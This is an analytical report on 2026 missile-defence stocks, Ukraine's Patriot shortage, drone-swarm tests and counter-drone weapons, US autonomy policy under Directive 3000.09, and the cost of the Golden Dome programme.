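| Fired in the 39 days to 8 April | 1,060–1,430 | 190–290 |
| Left in late July | 759–827 | 234–278 |

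The pre-war figure for THAAD is the later of two CSIS estimates. In April CSIS put the stock at about 360, which would have left as few as 70 interceptors at the ceasefire. By July it had raised the figure to 452, probably because older budget documents showed no deliveries to the United States between August 2023 and April 2027, while newer ones showed that missiles were already arriving. The revised figure is better, but estimates of how many interceptors remain still vary widely. Army Times (2026) reported that 38 per cent of the THAAD stock had gone by July, which matches the highest estimate of remaining interceptors in the table. The lowest estimate implies a loss of 48 per cent.

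Estimates of the pre-war Patriot stock also vary slightly. i24NEWS's *US has used "virtually all" long-range precision missiles in the Iran war* (2026) gives about 2,200, but nearly two-thirds were gone by late July on either figure. By November, CSIS estimated that the United States had used about two-thirds of its Patriots and half of its THAAD interceptors, according to NEWSru.co.il's *CSIS* (2026), an Israeli news report.

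In the first 39 days of the war, American crews fired between 27 and 37 Patriot missiles a day. Lockheed Martin was making about 650 a year, fewer than two a day, and about half of those went to other countries. Ukraine's armed forces were receiving about 950 interceptor drones a day at the end of 2025. Both kinds of interceptor were in short supply, but small workshops can make the drones quickly, whereas the missiles take years to order and build.

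The United States owns eight THAAD batteries, each with launchers for 48 interceptors, so July's stock would have filled the launchers of between five and six batteries once. Each battery also depends on a large radar, and the manufacturer has delivered only 13 to the United States. Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which have their own THAAD batteries, also fired a large part of their interceptors.

Cancian and Park warned in July that commanders might have to take more risks. Commanders could, for example, leave some bases or cities undefended, or fire one interceptor at each missile instead of two. With the 70 per cent hit rate from the earlier examples, firing one instead of two would raise the number of missiles getting through from 9 in every 100 to 30.

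The shortage also affected decisions about whether to attack. A ceasefire reached in June collapsed, and by late July the two sides were again exchanging fire. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026), the Pentagon had moved weapons from Asia and Europe to the Middle East, and a lack of interceptors reportedly persuaded President Trump to call off a major attack on Iran that month. If the report is right, it supports rivals' fear that missile defences make a country more willing to attack, since the United States held back when it had too few interceptors to protect its bases from retaliation. The restraint may not last, because *Munition Inventories* (Park, 2026) reports that Trump was considering a return to war when CSIS published its latest figures on 10 November.

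### Ukraine's empty launchers

Zelenskyy pointed out that every Patriot missile fired in the Gulf was one fewer that Ukraine could hope to receive. Ukraine had fired about 700 in four months of the previous winter. In October 2026 he said that the United States had supplied only 12 a month that year because of the war in the Middle East, and that Ukraine needed 150 (The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. supplied Ukraine with just 12 Patriot interceptor missiles per month* (2026)). That would be 1,800 a year, nearly three times what Lockheed Martin was making for all its customers.

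The effect was severe. Raufoglu's *Ukraine Critically Short Of Air Defenses* reports that Ukraine stopped no missiles in one large overnight attack in August. The Kyiv Post added up the Ukrainian Air Force's reports and found that crews had intercepted 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles (eight in September, 11 in October and seven in November). Frontline Data Lab, which works from public sources, estimated that Russia had launched 331 such missiles over 83 days. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) gets its 8% by dividing the first figure by the second.

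The 8 per cent figure is uncertain because the Air Force has not published the number of launches. If Russia had launched only 250, the rate would still have been about 10 per cent, far below the rate for jet-powered drones.

Axe (2026), in *How can Ukraine defend against 190 ballistic missiles a month?*, writes that Russia can launch up to 190 a month and that Ukraine stopped 7 per cent in October. This low rate is little evidence of how well a Patriot works, since 12 interceptors that never missed could stop only 12 of 190 missiles, or 6 per cent. Sources also told the Financial Times, cited by The New Voice of Ukraine, that launchers were empty.

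Ukraine and its allies disagree about the cause. The Financial Times reported that the Pentagon was holding up about 60 Patriot missiles, some of which European governments had already paid for. The United States must approve exports of the missile even from European stocks. *Ukraine still lacks the Pentagon's approval for missiles against Russian ballistic strikes* (Zoria, 2026) reports that on 4 December Ukrainian officials were still waiting for approval of several batches, while NATO insisted that nothing was blocked. The two accounts cover different things, since NATO's is about what allies have paid for and received. Sixty missiles would not have changed the autumn much. Russia was launching about 120 ballistic and hypersonic missiles a month, so even if every interceptor had hit its target, 60 could have stopped only half of one month's launches.

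Russia increased its ballistic missile strikes while Ukraine was running out of Patriot interceptors. The weaker defence made an existing weapon more useful, so Russia did not need a new one to get past the Patriot. This differs from the usual action-reaction pattern, in which an attacker responds to a stronger defence, as Russia probably did with the Geran-4.

### The warning about China

To defend bases and allies in the western Pacific, American crews would need the same types of interceptors they fired at Iranian missiles. China has thousands of missiles that can reach those bases and allies, and Cancian and Park judged the American stock too small for a war with China even before February. American officials may have taken THAAD parts from South Korea in March to replace losses in the Gulf. Japan reportedly learned that its order of 400 Tomahawk cruise missiles might arrive late.

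A war with China would also be harder to fight cheaply. Against Iran, American forces began replacing long-range missiles with short-range bombs on the fifth day, and by the fourteenth day long-range weapons made up less than 1 per cent of the weapons they used. They could do this because they had destroyed much of Iran's air defence. China's air defence is far stronger, so American aircraft would have to fire expensive missiles from a distance for longer. Chinese launchers would probably also survive longer, and each extra day of launches would use more interceptors.

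CSIS therefore describes a "window of vulnerability" lasting several years, a phrase Americans also used in the late 1970s. The present shortage is better documented than the vulnerability they feared then, since anyone, including Chinese planners, can read the production rates and delivery dates in budget papers. It is less clear whether the shortage makes war more likely. Cancian and Park suggest that American forces' recent combat experience may deter China until the stocks recover, because China has no recent combat experience and did badly in its last war, against Vietnam in 1979. This is plausible, but it depends on what Chinese leaders think of their own army, and outsiders know little about that.

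### Bigger factories for the same missiles

The United States responded mainly by ordering more of the missiles it already had. In late July the Army expanded a one-year Patriot contract with Lockheed Martin into a seven-year deal worth $58 billion. At $3.9 million a missile, that would buy about 2,100 a year, close to the company's target of 2,000 a year by 2030. The Pentagon then signed agreements with Northrop Grumman, General Dynamics and Lockheed Martin to expand the supply of parts.

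The Pentagon plans to triple the capacity to make Patriots and to raise THAAD capacity from 96 interceptors a year to 400. *Pentagon moves to triple Patriot, quadruple THAAD interceptor production* (Oliverio, 2026) gives the long-term goal as nearly 14,000 Patriot and THAAD interceptors and reports that a second company will make Patriot rocket motors. At full capacity, the factories would need almost six years to make 14,000, even if none went to allies. Congress also has to approve the money every year (Giangreco, 2026, *Lockheed Martin, General Dynamics get framework deals to surge Patriot, THAAD production*).

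Few of these missiles will arrive soon. The first two rows of the table show the Army's requests in the 2027 budget. The last two show Ukraine's orders, as reported in *Ukraine faces another year of critical Patriot interceptor shortages* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) and *Why Ukraine's new Patriot deal won't solve its biggest air defense problem?* (Mukhina, 2026).

| Order | Number | Deliveries |
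|---|---|---|
| Patriots for the US Army | 3,203 | from May 2029 |
| THAAD interceptors for the US Army | 857 | from mid-2029 |
| Older PAC-2 Patriots, made in Germany, for Ukraine | 600 | from 2027 |
| Newer PAC-3 Patriots for Ukraine | 500 | after 2030 |

According to Cancian and Park, factories used to deliver the first missile about 24 months after a contract, but a backlog of orders has stretched this to 36 months or more. Finishing the batch takes another year, and contract negotiations bring the total to about 52 months. Park writes that the problem is now time rather than money. CSIS expects THAAD stocks to return to their pre-war level by the end of 2029. Patriot stocks will also take at least three years from May 2026 to recover, and reaching the larger numbers that planners want will take several more.

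In Huntington's terms, this is a race in quantity, in which both sides mostly make more of the weapons they already have. The new contracts are for missiles already in service, and the factories mainly need more tools, workers and rocket motors. Even against drones, the American forces' main problem was that they had too few of the cheap weapons they had already developed. The prediction that mass attacks would lead to new interceptor missiles therefore holds for this war only if "new" means additional missiles rather than new types.

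The United States began expanding missile production before the Iran war, under President Biden, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had shown how many missiles a large war uses. The Iran war made the expansion more urgent. The shortage goes back to the 1990s, when American planners expected only short regional wars and cut their orders. In 1993 the Pentagon told defence companies to merge or find other business, and the number of large aerospace and defence contractors eventually fell from 51 to five. Missiles also get less funding priority than ships and aircraft, which are visible every day, while missiles sit in bunkers until a war. For a decade the United States bought an average of 225 Patriot missiles a year.

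The delay is much longer than in the drone war, where Ukraine was using interceptor drones in large numbers just over three years after the first Shahed attacks. Patriot production will not reach 2,000 a year until about eight years after Russia's invasion, although engineers designed the missile long before.

Even the larger factories may not keep up. If Russia launched 190 ballistic missiles a month, or 2,280 a year, firing two Patriots at each would take 4,560, more than twice the planned annual output for all of the roughly 19 countries that use the missile. Defenders would also have to destroy launchers before they fired, or choose which cities and bases to leave without protection.

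## Tests of autonomous attack swarms and defensive swarms

Almost every drone in the wars in Ukraine and the Gulf either flew a preset route or had a pilot steering it. Those wars show how defenders respond to mass attacks but are a poor guide to whether attack swarms would lead to defensive swarms. The evidence on swarms comes mostly from test ranges, manufacturers and state television, with a little from combat in Gaza and Ukraine.

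### What drones can do without a person

Manufacturers use the word "autonomous" for abilities that differ greatly. The table lists them roughly in order of difficulty.

| What the weapons do without a person | Example |
|---|---|
| Fly a set route | Basic Shahed |
| Steer the last stretch to a target that a person has chosen | Ukrainian interceptor drones that lock on to a Shahed |
| Find a target and attack it | Ship-defence guns in automatic mode |
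| Keep formation and avoid collisions | 50 aircraft at the US Naval Postgraduate School, 2015 |
| Divide tasks among themselves | A Chinese university's test with 200 drones, 2026 |
| Make a new plan in combat after losses or surprises | Still a goal in late 2025, according to most experts |

The order is only rough, because drones can hold a formation without recognising a target. Drones that hold a formation are a swarm in the minimal sense, but this changes little for the defender if they still fly where their crew sent them. Dividing targets among themselves matters more, because ten drones can then strike ten targets instead of all diving on the first one they find.

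### Swarm against swarm, 2015–2017

On 27 August 2015, a team at the Naval Postgraduate School in California flew two swarms of 25 small aircraft against each other, with all 50 in the air at once. According to the U.S. Navy's *ARSENL Reaches Its Ultimate Goal of 50 Autonomous UAVs in Flight* (2015), the aircraft followed leaders and exchanged information, and the team's previous record, set five weeks earlier, was 30 aircraft.

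The team then chose a form of capture the flag to make swarms compete, which the Naval Postgraduate School's *ARSENL Team Advances Team vs. Team Swarm Research* describes. Each swarm tries to land aircraft near the other side's flag and protects its own flag by "tagging" intruders in the air. In November 2016 the team flew two swarms of ten aircraft against each other.

On 9 February 2017 it flew against a rival team from the Georgia Tech Research Institute. Each side had ten foam-winged aircraft, but two failed at launch, leaving ten against eight. The aircraft were identical and the teams had written different software, so the three flights compared tactics. People sent only high-level commands, such as the order to engage, although a safety pilot stood by for each aircraft. Georgia Tech's *Swarms of Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Test New Dogfighting Skills* (2017) describes two simplifications.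 The aircraft could not shoot, so a computer on the ground decided when one was in a position to hit another. Every aircraft also knew where all the others were, including its opponents, because both sides shared their satellite positions, which a real enemy would not do.

The largest contest followed in April 2017. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the Pentagon, invited student teams from the Army, Navy and Air Force academies to fight mock battles above a military camp in California, in a cube of airspace 500 metres on a side. Each team could have up to 25 aircraft in play, including both fixed-wing planes and quadcopters, which can hover. Teams scored by hitting enemy aircraft with simulated weapons, landing on the enemy's flag, and launching aircraft quickly and keeping them in the air. The results come from DARPA's *Service Academies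 Swarm Challenge Pushes the Boundaries of Autonomous Swarm Capabilities* (2017).

| Match | Aircraft in play | Score | Hits in the air | Landings on the enemy's flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force v Army | 20 v 20 | 58–30 | 13–6 | 0–1 |
| Navy v Army | 20 v 25 | 70–37 | 16–8 | 5–3 |
| Navy v Air Force | 25 v 25 | 86–81 | 19–18 | 6–4 |

As the number of aircraft rose from 40 to 45 to 50, the number that reached a flag rose from one to eight to ten. This fits the first half of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern, in which growth on both sides helps the attacker before it helps the defender. The evidence is weak because there were only three matches and the students were learning between them. The contest also could not test the second half of the pattern, because 25 aircraft were far too few to fill the cube. Each had to guard a block of air about 170 metres on a side.

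In the Navy's match against the Army, quadcopters made only one of the 24 hits in the air, although Garfinkel and Dafoe hoped that hovering drones could guard a path before an attacker arrived. The number of aircraft in the final also strained the radio network, so both teams found it harder to send commands and change tactics.

The researchers had done most of their work on computers. Georgia Tech tested tactics first in a simulator that ran 30 times faster than real time, then in a detailed simulation with the actual flight software, and finally in the air. Don Davis, who led the division, says in Georgia Tech's *Student Teams Compete in Service Academies Swarm Challenge* (2017) that his team could run thousands of scenarios and use machine learning to refine its swarm-against-swarm tactics. Such simulations are a cheap way to compare tactics, but their results depend on what the programmer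 assumes about sensors and radios, and radios caused problems in the DARPA final.

### What a defensive swarm has to do

The drones in a defensive swarm must agree on where the attackers are, although each may see only some of them. They must then assign defenders to attackers, detect which attackers survive, and send other defenders after those.

The second job matters because defenders that choose alone waste effort. Suppose ten drones defend against ten attackers, and each defender has a 0.7 chance of destroying the attacker it goes after. If they take one each, three attackers get through on average. If each defender picks an attacker at random, some attackers face two or three defenders and others none. Each defender then has a 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 chance of destroying any particular attacker, so an attacker survives all ten with probability 0.93¹⁰, or 0.48, and nearly five get through on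 average. It would take 17 defenders choosing at random to do as well as ten that share out the attackers. If each defender chose the attacker closest to the site being defended, all ten might chase the same one, and nine would get through.

Sending each defender after the nearest attacker can fail even when no two defenders pursue the same one. In the following example, the attackers will hit their targets in 40 seconds.

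| | Time to reach attacker 1 | Time to reach attacker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender A | 20 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Defender B | 25 seconds | 60 seconds |

If defender A takes the nearer attacker, defender B needs 60 seconds to reach the other and arrives too late. If A leaves the nearer attacker to B, both defenders arrive in time. There are about 3.6 million ways to pair ten defenders with ten attackers, but mathematicians have known since the 1950s how to find the best pairing without trying them all. A small computer can do it almost instantly.

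Giving the computers good information is harder. If one computer makes all the assignments, the swarm depends on it and on the radio links to it. If each drone works out the assignments for itself, all of them need the same list of attackers, and a drone that misses a message may go after a target that another has already taken. If every drone had a direct link to every other, a group of 25 would need 300 links and a group of 100 would need 4,950. Drones can relay messages instead, which needs fewer links but takes longer.

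Sensing is harder still outside a test, where nobody broadcasts the attackers' positions. Small drones show up poorly on radar and look much like birds. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. Inside Unmanned Systems' *2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense* reports that investigators found the defenders had detected the drone but dismissed it as birds or clutter.

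A defender that fires with less certainty about its targets will hit more attackers but also more of its own aircraft. In October 2023, procedure at al-Tanf, an American base in Syria, required soldiers to identify a drone by sight before firing. Pettyjohn and Campbell recount that this took too long and the drone hit the base. In the Red Sea campaign, by contrast, American forces shot down one of their own F/A-18 fighters. In Ukraine both armies fly the same commercial models, so even a clear picture may not show whose drone it is. A defensive swarm would have to choose whether to fire many times in a few seconds, with its own drones flying among the targets.

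Flight time also limits a defensive swarm. The dome in the earlier calculation would need 10,000 launches an hour. A swarm that waits on the ground would be more practical, but it would depend on early detection.

### Attack swarms in China, the United States and Ukraine

China has shown the largest swarms. On 25 March 2026 state television broadcast a test-range demonstration of Atlas, a system made by the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC). CCTV+'s *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026) reports that the system picked out the command vehicle from three similar-looking targets without help, launched its drones and hit it. One operator can control up to 96 drones, the load of two launch vehicles. Each vehicle carries 48 drones and releases one every three seconds, so a full launch takes nearly two and a half minutes.

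Another test came from the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology. State television reported in January that one soldier had controlled more than 200 drones, according to Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) in *PLA Watch*, a newsletter from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. The drones used algorithms to divide up the work and switched between scouting, distracting the enemy and attacking. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reports that they can also fly in precise formations and scout several targets at once.

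Both tests probably show real coordination, but neither shows how the swarm would cope with a defence. CETC's engineers say their drones can finish a mission together "even with zero signal". The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) finds some support for this in similar claims by Chinese civilian developers, but that evidence is indirect at best. CETC has warned against judging a swarm by how impressive it looks. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) summarises a company article that lists survivability, situational awareness and planning among the tests of a useful swarm. The same article presents China as moving from isolated experiments to large-scale deployment.

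The American effort has focused more on software. The Pentagon gave Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero contracts for prototypes that could coordinate "hundreds or thousands" of uncrewed vehicles, according to The Cipher Brief. DARPA expects the United States could field swarms of up to 1,000 armed drones by 2027. In Europe, Saab has developed a system that should let Swedish soldiers control 100 drones at once, and Hungarian researchers have designed a 100-drone swarm with no central controller, modelled on flocks of animals.

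Reports of swarms in combat are few. In 2021 New Scientist reported that Israel had used an AI-guided drone swarm in Gaza that May. The Cipher Brief, citing the Wall Street Journal, writes that by late 2025 Ukrainian units had used software from a local company, Swarmer, more than 100 times against Russian positions. Each group had three to eight drones, which meets the usual minimum for a swarm. But 100 missions with eight drones each would involve only 800 drones, while Samuel Bendett, an American specialist on Russian drones, estimates that Russia alone makes at least 1.5 million first-person-view drones a year. Bendett told The Cipher Brief that the chips and battlefield data for swarms were available, but that "none of it has really come together yet". His main doubt was whether a swarm could adapt if its target moved or the situation changed. A Chinese swarm that flew through a bamboo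 forest in 2022 did not have to, since the obstacles were stationary and nobody shot at the drones.

Pettyjohn and Campbell describe an exercise in which CNAS asked teams of planners to defend American forces on the 42nd day of an imagined war over Taiwan, when both sides had used up most of their best missiles. One of the six attacks was a swarm of about 220 small drones that could reorganise itself after losses. Another used 30 jet-powered drones linked by a network that could also reorganise itself. The planners had small numbers of lasers, microwave weapons, guns, jammers and interceptor drones.

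In a CNAS exercise, Yonaguni, a Japanese island of less than 11 square miles, was much easier to defend than air bases about 100 miles apart on Mindanao in the Philippines. On Yonaguni one unit's weapons could cover another's, but each base on Mindanao needed its own weapons, and there weren't enough. CNAS wrote the attacks in advance, so the exercise cannot show how many drones would have got through. It provides better evidence that distance between targets helps the attacker, whether or not the attacking drones coordinate.

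### Interceptors that steer themselves

Defensive swarms are further behind. Sentinel, a system from the German start-up Alpine Eagle that sends a group of drones against an attacking group, is probably the closest to service. The Cipher Brief reports that the German armed forces have tested it and that it has flown against first-person-view drones in Ukraine, but gives no results.

SwarmShot is at an earlier stage, announced in October 2026 with no trial reported by its developers. CSG, a European defence company, is developing it with the American gunmaker Mossberg and a software firm, Palladyne AI. According to RBC-Ukraine's *У Європі розробляють багаторазові дрони-перехоплювачі SwarmShot*, it is a kit that arms a drone with shotgun ammunition, and several such drones could work together as a defensive swarm. Unlike interceptors that ram their targets, these drones would survive a successful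 attack and could go on to another target.

Interceptors that steer themselves but work alone have come further. The Swedish company Nordic Air Defence unveiled one, the K200, in November 2026 as an answer to Russia's jet-powered Gerans. Murdoch (2026), in *New Swedish interceptor takes aim at Russia’s jet-powered Geran drones*, reports that it hit nine targets out of ten in the company's tests and that more tests are planned in Ukraine. Ten tests are too few to pin down a success rate, because even if they were a fair sample, nine hits would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 56 to 99 per cent. The rate could be lower in combat. By official accounts, Ukraine's piloted interceptors succeeded in well over half of actual attacks but in only about a quarter of sorties.

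Between October 2023 and February 2024, soldiers of one US Army brigade in the Middle East shot down 93 of about 115 drones aimed at eight bases. They used guns, lasers and several kinds of interceptor. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that every prototype sent to the brigade failed, although the prototypes had easily beaten drones in the Army's own tests. Pettyjohn and Campbell blame tests that use unrealistic copies of enemy drones.

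Pettyjohn and Campbell rate the Coyote, a small jet-powered interceptor, as the most effective weapon in that fighting. It costs about $126,500, 3.6 times the estimated $35,000 cost of a Shahed. The Roadrunner, which can wait in the air and land again if it finds no target, costs around $500,000. China has reportedly tested a $10,000 one-way attack drone, the Feiling-300D, and a single Coyote costs nearly 13 times as much. The Surveyor, an interceptor developed with funding from former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and used in Poland and Ukraine, costs $15,000. Self-steering interceptors can therefore cost much less than the Coyote or Roadrunner, though none of these prices includes the radars that find the targets.

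### Weapons that could make defensive swarms unnecessary

A government worried about attack swarms may not need a defensive swarm. The strongest alternative is the high-power microwave weapon, which overloads a drone's electronics with a burst of energy. Its beam can disable every small drone within it, while guns, lasers and interceptors have to deal with targets one by one.

In August 2025, the American company Epirus used its Leonidas microwave weapon to bring down 49 quadcopters at once in a demonstration at a National Guard base in Indiana, according to The Cipher Brief. The US Army had tested another microwave system in the Philippines that May. China displayed its own truck-mounted microwave weapon, the Hurricane 3000, at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. Its maker, Norinco, claims a range of three kilometres against small drones and swarms, according to Morris and colleagues.

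That range is the main weakness. A small drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour crosses three kilometres in 108 seconds, which leaves no time to try anything else if the weapon fails. Four Hurricanes could just reach every corner of a base eight kilometres square, but they could not hit drones until the drones were almost at the fence. The energy can also damage friendly electronics, and Pettyjohn and Campbell expect China to protect some of its drones against it. They say microwaves can stop drones of up to about 25 kilograms, but a Shahed weighs about 200. Microwaves could therefore replace a defensive swarm in the last few kilometres around an important site, but something else would have to thin out the attack first.

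Israel has shot down drones with lasers, but the US Army's lasers have been disappointing. In 2024 the Army sent four vehicles with 50-kilowatt lasers to the Middle East, where soldiers found them cumbersome and ineffective. The Army has spent about $1.7 billion on lasers and microwaves since 2015. Its main microwave programme began only in 2022 and has received about $80 million.

Guns are cheap and available, but they have to fire very fast to hit small drones. The Army's radar-controlled gun, the land-based version of the ship-defence weapon, fires at least 3,000 rounds a minute. A two-second burst at that rate uses 100 rounds, which cost $8,000 at $80 each. The cannon on the Army's newer air-defence vehicle fires 200 rounds a minute, too few to put enough bullets in front of a small drone. Pettyjohn and Campbell therefore recommend shells that explode when they pass close to a target,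 which would make many ordinary cannon useful against drones.

Jamming probably still stops more drones than any other method, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. How well it works against a swarm depends on how much the drones need their radios. A swarm that coordinates by radio has more links to jam than a drone flying a set route, but its members may carry on alone when the links fail. If CETC's drones need no signal, as the company claims, jamming would be much less useful against them.

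*Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, published by the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in July 2026, describes a layered defence for a base five miles on a side. It would use four radars, 12 systems that detect and jam radio links, four interceptor launchers, and 16 handheld jammers. The equipment would cost $74 million, plus $5 million a year, and would need replacing after four or five years. The design has no defensive swarm, and CBO left out lasers and microwaves because American versions were still in development.

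Protecting a hundred bases would cost $7.4 billion, a hundred times as much as protecting one, because the equipment at one base cannot protect another. The planners faced the same problem on Mindanao. Defensive swarms would ease it only if they flew far and fast enough to protect several sites, which small battery-powered drones cannot do.

China's preparations are the best evidence against assuming that attack swarms will lead to defensive swarms. Its army and industry have worked on attack swarms for years and know what they can do. Yet China Military's *China's state television airs rare footage of PLA anti-drone laser, microwave equipment* (2026) describes live-fire drills in October that used lasers, microwaves and vehicles with both guns and missiles, a combination Chinese media call an "iron triangle". In January, a Chinese naval unit practised against waves of attack drones using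 missiles and other shipborne weapons. China may have defensive swarms that it has not shown, but its public effort is going into other weapons.

Defensive swarms still have one possible advantage, which is that interceptor drones fly further than guns or microwaves can shoot and cost much less than missiles. Ukraine has been short of trained pilots, each of whom can chase only one drone at a time. Defensive swarms will therefore most likely come from adding software to interceptors that armies already buy, so that one person can supervise several.

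### American spending on counter-drone weapons

American purchases also provide little evidence that attack swarms lead to defensive swarms. Pettyjohn and Campbell's September 2025 report traced ten years of Pentagon spending on anything that could stop a drone. By this broad measure, the Pentagon spent more than $11 billion in 2018 and planned about $7.4 billion for 2025. Much of the money bought weapons for other purposes, including $2 billion for Patriot and $1.3 billion for the Navy's SM-3 missile in 2018.

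Spending rose after attacks. In October 2016 the Islamic State launched more than 120 drone attacks in two days during the battle for Mosul, and spending peaked in 2018. It rose again after Russia invaded Ukraine. Between the two rises the Army lost interest, and its spending on weapons against small drones fell from $302 million in 2019 to about $70 million in 2020 and 2021, before reaching $760 million in 2022. This supports a weak form of the action-reaction claim, since attacks did cause governments to spend more. But the effort shrank as soon as American troops stopped facing drones every day, even though other armies were still using them.

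The Pentagon also spent $3.3 billion over the decade on research into laser and microwave weapons without bringing any into full service. The Army bought only 172 Coyotes in 2022 and 203 in 2023. The Pentagon has since set up a counter-drone task force, which is seeking more than $580 million for research and development in 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon’s Counter-Drone Task Force Seeks More Than $580 Million For R&D*.

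### Directive 3000.09 and the case for automatic defence

American policy makes it easier to automate defence than attack. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials normally have to approve any weapon that can select and engage targets by itself once switched on, first before formal development begins and again before troops receive it.

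The directive exempts some defensive weapons from this review. A person must supervise the weapon and be able to stop it, and it must be protecting a base with people in it, or a crewed ship or vehicle, against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. Its targets must be objects such as missiles and drones, not people. Automatic guns on warships worked this way long before the directive.

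The reasoning behind the exemption is fairly strong. A missile or drone flying at a base is easier to recognise as hostile than a vehicle on a road, the area is small, and a mistake is less likely to kill a bystander. The defender also has little time. In the Middle East, soldiers had between 30 seconds and two minutes to detect, identify and engage a drone, and Inside Unmanned Systems reports that the older software needed 14 clicks per engagement. Pettyjohn and Campbell conclude that large attacks will overwhelm operators who work manually, and want artificial intelligence to help choose targets and weapons.

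Larger attacks leave a human supervisor less time for each target. If 50 drones arrive within 30 seconds, as can happen over the Black Sea, the supervisor has 0.6 seconds for each. Nobody can judge targets at that speed, so in practice the supervisor decides when to start and stop the system. That may be acceptable at a remote base with no friendly aircraft nearby. It is much riskier near a civilian airport, or over the Gulf in March 2026, where Kuwaiti crews shot down three American fighters even though people were making the decisions.

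In the United States, a defensive swarm that guarded one base would probably be exempt from senior approval, while one that patrolled a whole region might not be. An attack swarm that chose its own targets, as Atlas did in its demonstration, would need that approval. American forces could therefore adopt autonomy first for defence, but the software might later spread to attack. SwarmShot's developers plan to build it first for the Gremlin-X, a small quadcopter that can also carry out precision strikes. Software that assigns interceptors to attacking drones could be adapted to assign bombers to ground targets with fairly modest changes, and a rival would find it hard to tell which version a unit had.

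The directive binds only the United States, however. In China and Ukraine the swarms that have appeared in public so far are for attack.

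## Golden Dome and the Russian and Chinese response

After the Iran war, the United States mostly ordered more of the missiles it already had. But Golden Dome, its plan for defending its own territory, includes a new kind of interceptor that would wait in orbit and hit an enemy missile within minutes of launch. President Trump began the plan in January 2025 with an executive order to prepare for missile attacks "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", which covers Russia and China as well as North Korea.

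Trump first called the plan the Iron Dome for America, a misleading name for a defence against intercontinental missiles. *Dome of Delusion*, published by the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that favours limits on weapons, argues that success against slower, shorter-range weapons has given the public a false idea of how well missile defence would protect a whole country.

### Layers, schedule and money

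The Pentagon has published little about what it will build and refused CBO's requests for briefings, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). CBO therefore designed its own system to meet the terms of Trump's order and estimated its cost in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* lists the four layers of interceptors.

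| Layer | Interceptors in CBO's design | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| Space | 7,800 satellites | ICBMs and hypersonic gliders |
| Upper surface | 60 at each of three sites | ICBMs |
| Lower surface | 48 SM-3s at each of four sites | ICBMs and hypersonic gliders |
| Regional | THAAD, SM-6 and Patriot missiles at 35 sites | ICBMs, gliders and cruise missiles |

Trump said he expected a fully operational system before his term ends in January 2029, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, described a slower, two-stage schedule. By 2028 the Pentagon will link existing weapons to stop a surprise attack on the country's leaders or an attack by a small nuclear power. The second stage, due in 2035, depends on lasers and other technology still in development.

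The space-based interceptors are at an early stage. Twelve companies are competing for $3.2 billion in prizes, which the Space Force will pay as they pass four milestones. All 12 had passed ground tests by August 2026. In flight tests starting in 2027, each team that sends an interceptor to a chosen point in space will earn $126 million, and the first to do so will earn another $40 million. Reaching a fixed point is much easier than hitting a missile that is still accelerating. In July, the government also awarded $1.75 billion for satellites to support Golden Dome (Singsit, 2026, *SDA awards $1.75bn contracts to build AMDT3 satellites for US Golden Dome*).

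Golden Dome's future funding is uncertain. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in a one-off spending law in 2025, and the programme office has committed all of it, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). For 2027 the Pentagon asked for only $398 million in its regular budget and $17.1 billion through another one-off law, which the Senate majority leader thought unlikely to pass. A Senate committee proposed adding $9.4 billion to the regular budget instead, and demanded an independent cost estimate.

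The published estimates are far apart:

| Estimate | Total | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, 2025 | $175 billion | under three years |
| Guetlein, March 2026 | $185 billion | 10 years |
| CBO, May 2026 | $1.2 trillion | 20 years |
| Todd Harrison, American Enterprise Institute | $250 billion to $2.4 trillion | varies with the design |

Guetlein says outsiders have misunderstood the design, which is largely secret. CBO replies that the Pentagon must be planning a smaller system, expecting other budgets to pay for part of it, or both. Harrison's range is wide mainly because nobody outside the programme knows how many interceptors the Pentagon wants in orbit.

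### Why interceptors in orbit need such large numbers

The US Air Force began studying space-based interceptors in 1961, and Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative produced a design called Brilliant Pebbles, which the government cancelled in 1993. Space-based interceptors could destroy a missile while its engines are burning, before it releases its warheads and decoys. That would take away the advantage that attackers gained cheaply by putting several warheads on one missile (MIRV). But an ICBM's engines burn for only three to five minutes, so an interceptor has to be close by at launch. CBO assumed orbits 300 to 500 kilometres up, where a satellite circles the Earth in about an hour and a half and spends most of that time out of reach of any given launch site.

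The *absentee ratio* is the number of satellites in orbit for each one within reach of a launch. CBO sized the system to keep 20 within reach at all times, so that the defence could fire two at each of ten ICBMs. That takes 7,800 satellites in orbit, according to CBO's explanation quoted in TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*, which gives an absentee ratio of 390. Thin air at that height drags each satellite down after about five years, so the United States would have to launch nearly 1,600 replacements a year and about 30,000 satellites over 20 years. At $22 million each, they bring the cost of the space layer to $743 billion, more than 60 per cent of CBO's total.

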